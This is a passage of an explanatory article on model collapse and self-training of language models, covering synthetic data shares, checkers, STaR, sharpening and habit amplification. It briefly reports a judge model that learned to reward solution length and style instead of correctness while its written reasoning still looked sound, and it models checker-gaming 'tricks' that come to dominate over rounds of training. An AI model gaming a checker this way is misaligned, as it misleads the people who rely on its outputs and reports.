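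### When a small synthetic share stops progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even 1%, enlarging the dataset eventually stops improving the model. The theorem applies to any fixed share above zero, so the 1% is only an example, as is the 0.1% given in *Context Collapse*.

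Their proof also uses linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. The real data follow the weights w*, and the synthetic data follow slightly different weights, w* + δ. With unlimited data the noise averages out, and the model learns a compromise, w* + pδ, where p is the synthetic share. If the inputs are independent and on the same scale, the remaining squared error is

p² · |δ|²

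Adding more data with the same mixture cannot reduce this error. But when p is 1%, this error is only a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone.

Suppose the synthetic data come from a model that learned from a million real examples and whose only error comes from noise. With 1% synthetic data, the error that remains however large the dataset gets equals the ordinary error from noise at about ten billion examples. With 10% synthetic data, the two are equal at 100 million examples, and with 50%, at four million. If that model is also biased, for example because developers sampled from it at a low temperature, progress stops at a smaller dataset size.

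Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. In their theory, this pattern can reverse once a model has more weights than training examples, but making the model larger does not eliminate the harm. They report that experiments with GPT-2 support the theory.

The two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The regression with accumulation matches both groups' predictions. Its error stays bounded, but after 100 rounds it is 63% higher than the first model's, even though the model trains on 100 times as much data.

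Their assumptions also differ. Dohmatob and colleagues kept the difference δ between real and synthetic data fixed while the dataset grew. If developers add new real data in every round, the model that generates the synthetic data can improve, and δ can shrink.

### What fresh real data adds

In the accumulation experiments, all the real data arrived in the first round. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove in *From Collapse to Improvement* that under these conditions, no method of training on later data can do better than the best possible use of the original data. The later data contain no new information about the source, though a developer who used the original data badly might still improve by training on them.

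They then study a simplified next-word predictor that trains on M words per round and discards all older data. A share f of the words comes from the source, and the latest model writes the rest. The average squared error in round k is

R(k) = D/M + (1 − 1/M) · (1 − f)² · R(k−1)

The first term is the error of a model trained on M real words, where D is here the diversity of the source. The second term is the error inherited from the previous round. If 10% of the words are real, about 81% of the squared error carries over to the next round. With large samples, the total settles at 5.3 times the error of training on M real words.

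If the datasets keep growing without limit, any fixed real share above zero eventually brings the error to zero. Guaranteeing an improvement in every round is harder, and with 10% real data the formula requires each dataset to be about 5.3 times as large as the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. The dataset grew about 1.4 times in the first step and 7.5 times in the second, so only the second step exceeded 5.3 times.

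Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots. It became much worse when trained only on synthetic plots. Their results for mixtures with new real plots are hard to interpret because the paper gives the real share in one condition as both 25% and 75%, and describes another condition as both improving and not improving.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study the case in which developers keep all old data, add a mixture of real and synthetic data in every round, and cannot tell the two apart. The model is again a bell curve, in any number of dimensions. If a new batch makes up a share w of the pool and a share f of the batch is real, then adding it multiplies the old error in the mean by 1 − f·w. They prove that the fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when

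Σₖ f(k) · w(k) = ∞

With batches of equal size, w(k) is roughly 1/k. If the real share f is fixed, the sum is f × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so any fixed share above zero is enough. The real share can even fall towards zero, provided it falls very slowly. A share of 1/ln(k), which is still about 7% in round one million, is enough, but 1/√k falls too fast.

How fast the error falls depends heavily on the real share. When more than half of each new batch is real, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total amount of data, just as it would with real data alone. When less than half is real, it falls only as

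N^(−2f)

The table compares the formulas for discarding and keeping old data, assuming large samples:

| Real share of new data | Old data discarded, dataset size fixed: error compared with training on real data only | Old data kept: how much larger the pool must become to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | Slightly more than 2 times |
| 25% | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 32 times |
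| 1% | 50 times | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 0% | As high as after training on one real word | The error never halves |

The error can also rise before it falls. In simulations that began with 20 real examples and added 10 examples per round, the error rose by 25% before falling when a tenth of the new data was real. With no new real data, it rose by 74% and stayed there. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the squared error in the mean at most doubles under accumulation, whatever the batch sizes.

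They also trained an image model on small photographs. With any share of real data above zero, its images were better in every later round than in the first. But when that share was small, the images stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory does not predict. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) likewise finds that a model trained on contaminated data can approach the true source at a rate limited by the share of real data.

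### Whether to remove synthetic data

Removing synthetic data helps most when it makes up most of a large pool. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, when the pool held a million examples and 5% to 10% of each new batch was real, training on the real examples alone would reduce the squared error about a thousandfold. When most of the new data is real, the benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

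If developers discard old data, synthetic data can still be useful because it carries some information from earlier rounds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) covers the case where each round uses equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data. The best weight for the real data is then about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When the task is to estimate an average, this weight reduces the long-run squared error to 62% of the error from new real data alone, compared with 67% when both kinds are weighted equally.

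Using an imperfect detector can therefore be worse than using none if developers don't replace the text it removes. Suppose 10% of new text is real, and a detector removes 90% of the synthetic text along with 5% of the real text. The real share rises to 51%, but only 18.5% of the text remains. Without the detector, the error in Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula settles at 5.3 times that of an all-real dataset. With it, the error settles at 1.3 times if developers collect enough extra text to restore the original size, and at 7.1 times if they don't. This calculation also assumes that the detector removes real text at random, but a detector that mistakes unusual human writing for AI text would remove part of the tail.

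### One outside example per round

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) calculate that adding one real example in every round of training can prevent collapse in some simple models. Their paper, *Lost in Retraining*, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026.

The proof covers exponential families, a class of distributions with the form

f(s) = exp(Σₐ θₐ φₐ(s)) / Z

Here s is a possible observation, each φ measures one of its features, the θs are the adjustable weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Standard training sets the weights so that each feature has the same average in the model as in the data. The paper's examples include the Ising model, which describes switches that are each up or down, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls in an hour.

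If the switches don't influence each other and the model trains only on its own output, it eventually produces only sets with every switch up or only sets with every switch down. With one outside example per round, the weights keep moving but no longer get stuck. Their long-run distribution is proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q ‖ f))

where m is the number of outside examples per round and q is their source. The number of synthetic examples does not appear in this formula. One outside example prevents collapse whether the model adds 50 of its own or a billion.

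Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula also applies to a word predictor that receives one real word per round. With large samples, the predictor's long-run error is D/3, the same as after training on three real words. One real word per round therefore prevents a total loss of variety, but it is far too little to preserve what the model originally learned about the source.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, can also prevent collapse. It worked in the Ising model, but the version they tried for the Poisson distribution failed without outside data. Borkar (2025) proves in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that even a minor outside source of data changes the long-run result.

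King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents the finding as a basis for preventing collapse in larger systems such as ChatGPT. Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that large neural networks have so many weights that they operate in a very different regime from the one the theory assumes.

### How actual training compares

Training on web text most closely resembles accumulation with fresh real data, because old pages remain available in archives and people keep writing new ones. Kazdan and colleagues consider this the most realistic case and think it is unlikely to lead to collapse.

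Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied an AI-text detector to 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that about 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship. In 2026, the share was 9.3% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

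Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date in their code, and these were not a random subset, so the figure may not hold for all new pages. Pew notes that a study of pages from the Internet Archive found a similar share, 35%. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) cites a higher estimate for articles alone, from a Graphite study that found AI had written about as many online articles as people had.

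If about two thirds of new text is human-written, the real share is above the 50% at which progress slows sharply in Turgeman and Tirer's theory. If the figure for articles applied to all new text, the real share would be close to 50%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, a synthetic share of 10% leaves 1% of the error that training on synthetic data alone would produce, and a share of 35% leaves about 12%.

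These comparisons are rough because a share of web pages is not a share of training data. Pages differ in length, detectors make mistakes, and developers select what they use. The theories also treat synthetic text as random output from the latest model, but much AI text on the web comes from other models, and people supplied the prompts and chose what to publish. Their choices can add information from outside the loop, but models trained on similar data may share errors.

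Kazdan and colleagues point out that engineers filter training data heavily for quality, a step missing from their own experiments. But a quality filter does not necessarily remove synthetic text. It could keep a well-written AI page that gives the wrong year for a treaty and remove an accurate but clumsy page written by a person.

Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes an Nvidia tool for producing such data, cites work on rephrasing web pages and on inventing personas that match real-world population statistics. Both methods draw on human writing or real statistics, so neither is a closed loop.

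But Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* that language models trained from scratch tended to perform worse as the synthetic share of their training data rose. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the highest safe synthetic share depends on the task.

The theories are also less informative about rare content. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these theories describe what happens after unlimited rounds of training, while developers train for a limited number of rounds with limited real data. Even if a given share of real data eventually brings the average error to zero, the next few models can still lose a rare fact. To keep that fact, developers need training data that contain it, and a high share of human-written text does not guarantee that.

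## When self-training improves a model

Training a model on its own output can also improve it, although a simple argument seems to rule this out. A model's samples depend only on its weights, the prompts and random numbers, and random numbers contain no information about the world. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from, so weights trained on these samples contain no more information about the world than the old weights and the prompts did. It seems to follow that the new model can't be better than the old one.

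The step about processing is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to repeated training. Let X be what the model should learn and Z(k) its weights in round k. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing the weights would reduce someone's uncertainty about X. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, then

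I(X; Z(k+1)) ≤ I(X; Z(k))

In practice some information is usually lost, as in model collapse.

The theorem is correct, but the argument can fail in two ways. First, if something outside the model helps select the training samples, the training data no longer depend only on weights, prompts and chance. Second, even with no outside help, a model can perform better without containing more information.

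### Information that takes work to use

The number 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97. In information-theoretic terms, anyone who has the number already has its factors, but finding them takes computation. Suppose a model can find them only by writing out dozens of trial divisions. If developers train it on the factors it found, the trained model may give them immediately. Someone with unlimited computing power could have worked them out without the training, but the trained model is more useful.

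*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes a similar point using the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned to play at a superhuman level from games against itself, without human examples. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, so by the standard measures the large trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone.

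As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues, more computation can make existing information accessible, but new facts about the world have to come from observation, experiment or independent checking.

### What a checker adds

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the checker accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 79% of the 34 it keeps are right. A checker that works at chance accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, so 30% of the solutions it keeps are still right.

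The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of right solutions for each wrong one:

odds after checking = odds before × (share of right solutions accepted / share of wrong solutions accepted)

Here a solution's odds of being right are nine times as high once the checker accepts it. The table shows how many of the accepted solutions are right for different solvers, and how that changes if the checker accepts only 1% of wrong solutions.

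| Solver's accuracy | Checker accepts 10% of wrong solutions | Checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

The harder the problems, the more reliable the checker has to be. If only 1% of a model's solutions are right, a checker that accepts all of those and rejects 99% of the wrong ones still leaves about as many wrong solutions as right ones.

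If the checker's verdicts S come from outside the model, the data-processing inequality gains a term:

I(X; Z(k+1)) ≤ I(X; Z(k)) + I(X; S | Z(k))

The new term is the information that the verdicts add to what the weights already contain. In the example, one verdict provides about 0.46 bits of information about whether a solution is right, while a verdict from a checker that does no better than chance provides none. Random sampling produces a variety of solutions, and the checker, which can't write any itself, picks out the right ones.

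*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested how self-training depends on the checker's precision, which is the share of the programs it accepts that are correct. A code model wrote programs, a fixed procedure ran them, and the model trained on those that passed. With a strict check, the gains accumulated over rounds, and on all 25 held-out tasks the model did better than one trained on supplied examples. As precision rose from 25% to 100%, the improvement grew roughly in line with it. A strict check with 8 samples gave better results than a partial check with 32, so extra sampling did not make up for weak checking.

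### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

An early version of this method for written reasoning is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. In each round, the model wrote out its reasoning for the questions, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They then trained GPT-J on this reasoning and used the new model to write the next set. Each round of training started from the original weights to avoid overfitting.

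The loop stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining questions, because a question it never gets right adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answers to the questions it had failed, as hints, and asked for reasoning that led to them. They removed the hints before training, so the text looked as though the model had found the answers unaided.

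GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained to answer without writing out steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, STaR reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points above GPT-J trained to answer directly and close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times as large.

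The answer key was the information from outside the model, but checking answers against it lets through lucky guesses as well as sound reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at five-option questions are sound and always succeed, and the other 60% amount to guesses, which are right 20% of the time. Of every 100 attempts, 52 would be accepted, and 12 of those would be lucky guesses. Almost a quarter of the training data would contain bad reasoning. A proof checker avoids this problem because it tests every step.

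Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also trains on the model's wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, so training raises the probability of each right answer with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a weight of 0.25.

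If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the question provides no training signal, so this method can stall as STaR does. This happens with about 6% of questions if the model is right 30% of the time, and with about 92% if it is right 1% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is a well-known example of this training. According to Li and colleagues, its developers rewarded correct answers and a fixed format for separating the reasoning from the answer. Li and colleagues also cite AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a proof checker. They argue that a right-or-wrong reward is more efficient than copying a reference solution. If a problem has 1,000 equally good solutions, copying one of them takes about 10 bits of information to specify which one, and those bits are unrelated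 to whether the solution is correct.

### When the model is its own checker

In self-rewarding, a model writes several answers and scores them itself, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompts are the only outside information, so any improvement has to come from knowledge the model already had but did not reliably use. Such improvement is plausible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes much less work than finding those factors.

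*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of training sharpening. Its simplest version scores an answer by the probability the model gives the whole answer. Greedy decoding often fails to find the most probable answer because it chooses one token at a time. For example, a model might start with "A" 60% of the time and then pick one of ten equally likely endings, and start with "B" 40% of the time and then give one particular ending 90% of the time. Greedy decoding would start with "A" and produce an answer with a probability of 6%, while the most probable answer starts with "B" and has a probability of 36%.

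Sharpening draws many samples from a model, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on it. If the model gives its most probable text a probability of 37%, ten random samples will include that text about 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that once the text's probability rises above 50%, greedy decoding is certain to find it. The trained model can therefore produce in one attempt what used to take many.

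The method works only if the best text is among the samples. If that text has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 0.003% and appears once in roughly 38,000 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling and scoring needs more samples the rarer the best text is. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit for some kinds of model.

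They drew 50 answers to each question and trained the model on the most probable one. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These figures come from the best version saved during each training run, so a developer without an answer key to identify that version would probably see somewhat smaller gains.

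High probability is also an imperfect sign of quality. Every additional token lowers the probability of a text, so the method favours short answers. When applied to GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method selected answers that left out useful reasoning, and accuracy fell. Sharpening makes a model worse when its most common answer is wrong. If a model answers a question with the right year 30% of the time and a particular wrong year 50% of the time, sharpening towards the most common answer makes it give that wrong year every time.

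A stricter self-check can improve a model more. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers. Each model wrote up to eight solutions per question, then judged each solution for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. In the strictest version, the model judged every solution five times on each criterion, and the researchers kept only those that passed all 15 checks. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 10.0 points higher on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest and 6.7 points higher on the HMMT contest. The paper's abstract reports the sum of these gains, 16.7 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, improved less consistently.

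Repeated judging helps to the extent that the errors are independent. In the earlier example, requiring two independent acceptances would raise the share of accepted solutions that are right from 79% to 97%. But if a model has wrongly learned that a treaty dates from 1848, it may approve that year all 15 times. Strict judging also has a drawback when the model writes few solutions per question, because too few pass.

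Lee and Liang trained for a single round, whereas Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier judgments. The judge had to infer unstated criteria from a conversation and decide whether a reply met them. It accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so nothing within the loop revealed the drift.

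### A gain without any checking

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) improved models by training them on their own solutions to programming problems, without checking whether the solutions were correct. Each model wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, and the researchers removed only empty answers and one-line stubs before training. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had solved 42.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, and solved 55.3% after training. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

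Zhang and colleagues propose that self-training helps because a model should be more certain at some points than at others. After "if n ==" in a program, usually only one token is right, and any randomness is harmful. At the start of a function, several approaches may work and some randomness is useful, so no single temperature suits both places. They sampled training data from the model at a chosen temperature and, in their main experiments, discarded unlikely tokens. Training on these samples made bad tokens much less likely where only one token was right, while keeping several good options where there was a choice. Without this training, changing the temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

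In an extreme test, the researchers sampled outputs at a temperature of 2 without excluding any tokens from sampling. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish. The model still scored 48.1% after training on them, although this was the best result from many combinations of training length and sampling settings. The improvement can't have come mainly from copying correct programs.

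This result does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the model already had the ability and training made it easier to use. The researchers also supplied some guidance by choosing the sampling settings. Discarding unlikely tokens relies on the assumption that they are usually mistakes. That is reasonable for program syntax, but in a text about history an unlikely token may be a rare fact. The researchers tested only one round of self-training, and losses of rare facts would add up over many rounds.

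Lee and Liang got the opposite result when they trained Qwen3-4B on its own unchecked code. Its scores fell on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and rose only when the model filtered the code first. The sampling settings may explain part of the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8. In tests without truncation, Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the sampling temperature for the training data times the temperature in the final test was about 1.2. The starting models and problems also differed.

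### Two loops that made models worse

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether repeated self-training fails only in tiny models. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 models, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then trained further on that text.

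After three rounds, the average score on six standard tests had fallen by 0.9 to 2.2 points, and perplexity on the original training data had risen in every condition. These losses are small compared with the collapse of models that train for many rounds. As a control, the researchers trained the models on a billion tokens of real text. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose, which indicates that the training method did not cause the losses. The 13-billion-parameter model's average hardly changed, but it was still higher than after a round of generated text.

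They also tried filtering for quality. For one round with the smaller model, they generated three times as much text as they needed, sorted it by the model's own perplexity, and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.9 before training. Low perplexity is weak evidence that a text is true or useful. Lee and Liang also relied only on the model to judge its outputs, but their test was closer to what they wanted to improve.

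Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights on their own output for five rounds. In each round, a model trained on 5,000 of its own programs. The researchers either used all its output, kept only programs that passed a fixed external rule, or kept the quarter that the model rated highest. One external rule required a program to compile, meaning its syntax was valid. Another set limits on length and repetition. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, using the best filter of each kind.

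| Model | Before | No filter | External rule | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model's final score was far below its starting score. Song and colleagues conclude that a stable loop needs external checking, but their results do not show this directly. Filtering by the model's own rating gave the highest final score for three of the four models, although on another test, MBPP+, it did worse than no filter for three of the four. None of their external rules tested whether a program was correct. Requiring programs to compile raised the share of runnable programs in Qwen2.5-Coder's training data from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still be wrong, for example by always returning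 zero.

They do explain how self-review can stop working. If a reviewer accepts solution y with probability a(y), the filtered training data follow

p_kept(y) ∝ p(y) · a(y)

When a(y) is the same for everything the model is likely to write, it cancels out and the filter has no effect. In one study's clearest case, a model's ratings of its own code rose while the share of correct programs fell. This judge became too lenient, whereas Li and colleagues' judge became too strict. Both judges changed along with the model, and nothing outside the loop corrected them.

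The successes and failures differ mainly in what selected the training data and how long the loop ran. STaR and the strict program check improved models over many rounds. In both, the check stayed fixed and tested something close to the goal. Huang, Lee and Zhang and their colleagues got gains without an outside check, but each ran only one round. A model's unused knowledge can support some improvement, but that knowledge is limited, and each round adds errors. Training for the OLMo-2 models did not even have a clear goal, since there is no right way to continue a random web page.

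The starting model probably matters too. Lee and Liang began with models already trained to reason, and found smaller and less consistent gains in the weakest one. Song and colleagues' models solved between 17% and 37% of problems at the start, so most of the unfiltered programs they were trained on were wrong.

### What selection costs

A perfect checker does not favour one right solution over another. If a model uses two valid methods in a ratio of 4 to 1, filtering leaves that ratio unchanged, and only random sampling errors alter it. Sharpening increases it. The reinforcement-learning version studied by Huang and colleagues aims for

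p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty, as in preference training. With β at 0.5, the exponent is 3 and the ratio becomes 64 to 1. The rarer method almost disappears, although it works just as well.

Filtering can also shift training towards easy problems. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine tenths of the accepted solutions will then be for easy problems. STaR's hints partly correct this by adding reasoning for problems the model failed to solve.

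In practice, self-training does not always reduce the variety of a model's outputs, with or without selection. In the Apple experiments, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. The gain was larger than for single attempts, so the model's attempts still differed in approach.

A more serious problem is that a model may learn to satisfy the checker without solving the task. Li and colleagues saw a related failure when training a judge to recognise correct solutions. By accident, all their correct examples came from Google's Gemini, which writes long solutions, and all the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's MiMo, which writes shorter ones. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. Its written reasoning still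 appeared to assess the mathematics, so reading it would not have exposed the fault. Mixing the sources fixed the problem.

Inconsistent judging did less damage. In another of their experiments, a judge scored 1,000 replies 16 times each, and its verdicts on every criterion stayed the same across all 16 scorings for only 24% of the replies. Training with this judge still worked well because its random errors largely cancelled out.

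A small consistent error can eventually outweigh a checker's general accuracy. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones. One solution in 1,000 uses a trick that the checker always accepts. At first there are 300 right solutions for every trick, but each round of filtering and perfect retraining multiplies the ratio of tricks to right solutions by 1/0.9. After about 54 rounds, tricks are as common as right solutions, and with further rounds they increasingly outnumber them. In the long run, the model mostly produces whatever kind of solution the checker accepts most often, even if most of what it accepts at first is right.

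The same process can turn ordinary choices into preference training, without anyone writing examples or defining a reward. Suppose people ask a model for two versions of a text and publish the one they prefer, and developers train the next model on the published texts. If people always prefer a cheerful version to a neutral one, and 10% of the model's texts are cheerful, then 19% of the published texts will be cheerful. If each new model matches the proportions in its training data, the share rises to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% over the next four rounds.

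In a 2024 paper cited by Song and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated training on curated outputs optimises the preferences of the people who choose them. The filtering formula shows why. If the same choices apply in every round and the model learns perfectly, then after k rounds

p_k(y) ∝ p₀(y) · a(y)^k

This matches the formula for preference training, with log a(y) as the reward and 1/k as the penalty strength β. Each further round has the same effect as weakening that penalty. Developers who train on popular AI-written pages may therefore be doing preference training without intending to, and without choosing the penalty strength.

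### Models that train on each other's output

Output from a different model can contain information that a model's own output lacks. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied this with pairs of models. Each pair shared a collection of books, and each model also had private data, science questions for one and school mathematics problems for the other. In each round, both models wrote new text, the researchers pooled it, and both trained on a mixture of the pool and their original data.

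The table shows the average error in predicting the next token for Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights after eight rounds. Lower numbers are better.

| Model and task | At the start | No generated text | Half generated text | Only generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
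| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

With a half-and-half mixture, each model improved considerably on the other's subject and lost little or nothing on its own. With only generated text, the models still improved on the other's subject but got worse on their own. Vu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, linear regression models that each have incomplete data can all approach the true weights by exchanging outputs. For example, if a particular input never varies in one model's data, that model can't learn the input's effect from its own data, but it can learn it from another model's answers.

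Part of the gain in the experiment may have come from the prompts. To produce the shared text, the researchers had each model continue prompts from its private data, so the text could include real mathematics problems as well as what the mathematics model had learned from them. A test with prompts from public text would show how much the models' own writing contributes.

The models' answers also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' answers were in meaning, using a score that is 1 when the vectors representing the answers are identical. In a pair of Llama models whose training data was half generated text, the score rose over 15 rounds from 0.73 to 0.88 for science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 for mathematics problems. Without generated text, both scores fell. For the shared books, the score rose in both cases, from 0.50 to 0.64 with generated text and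 to 0.59 without it.

Some of this convergence happens because both models learn the right answers. But the models can also pick up each other's mistakes and habits, and once they share an error, neither one's output will help correct it in the other. The models also gain less from the exchange as they become more alike, because each one's output contains less that is new to the other.

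## How small habits grow across rounds of training

A habit that appears in 1% of a model's outputs can become more common over rounds of training through drift or amplification. Drift comes from the same sampling error that removes rare words in model collapse. It can raise or lower the habit's share in a single run, but the average over many runs stays at 1%. With amplification, something favours the habit in every round, so its average share rises.

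Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after k rounds they are 1.5ᵏ to 99.

| Round | Share of outputs with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The change in the first round is hard to notice. The habit goes from about 10 cases in 1,000 outputs to 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise to 37% after ten rounds is too large to be chance, which typically changes the share by only about 0.3 percentage points over ten rounds if each model trains on 10,000 outputs from the previous one.

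Repeating the whole process also helps to distinguish drift from other causes, because drift's direction varies between runs. Linguists have a similar problem when a word or a grammatical form spreads. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes drift as the null model, the explanation that researchers should rule out before they look for another.

A filter or reward that favours a habit can amplify it. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) warned that a model's preferences in word choice, tone and flow could reinforce themselves when its text is reused as training data. Habits can also grow without a filter or reward if models learn some habits more easily than others.

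### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from someone who learned in the same way. Linguists use the idea to study how languages change as they pass from speaker to speaker. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to each possible language h before it hears anything. After hearing some data d, it updates these probabilities:

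P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h)

The learner then adopts a language and produces data for the next learner. If each learner draws its language at random from its updated probabilities, then after many learners the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals the prior probability of that language, whatever the first learner spoke.

To see why, suppose one learner's language h is a random draw from the prior. The language and the data d it produces then have the joint probability P(d | h) · P(h). The next learner sees d and uses Bayes' rule to draw a language. This new language and d have the same joint probability, so the new language is also a draw from the prior. Chains that start elsewhere move towards the prior because every learner applies it again, while the first speaker's data enter only once. This movement towards the prior requires that a chain can get from any language to any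 other.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, A and B. In one version, each learner starts with a 60% prior for A and hears one utterance. Half of all utterances fit both languages equally well, and the rest point to the speaker's language 95% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of adopting A is 36% for the first learner, 50% for the second and 59% for the fifth.

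The result changes when learners always adopt the most likely language. In this example, they choose A after every ambiguous utterance, and B only after an utterance that points to B.

| Prior probability of A | Long-run share of A if learners draw at random | Long-run share of A if learners pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 96% | 96% | 100% |

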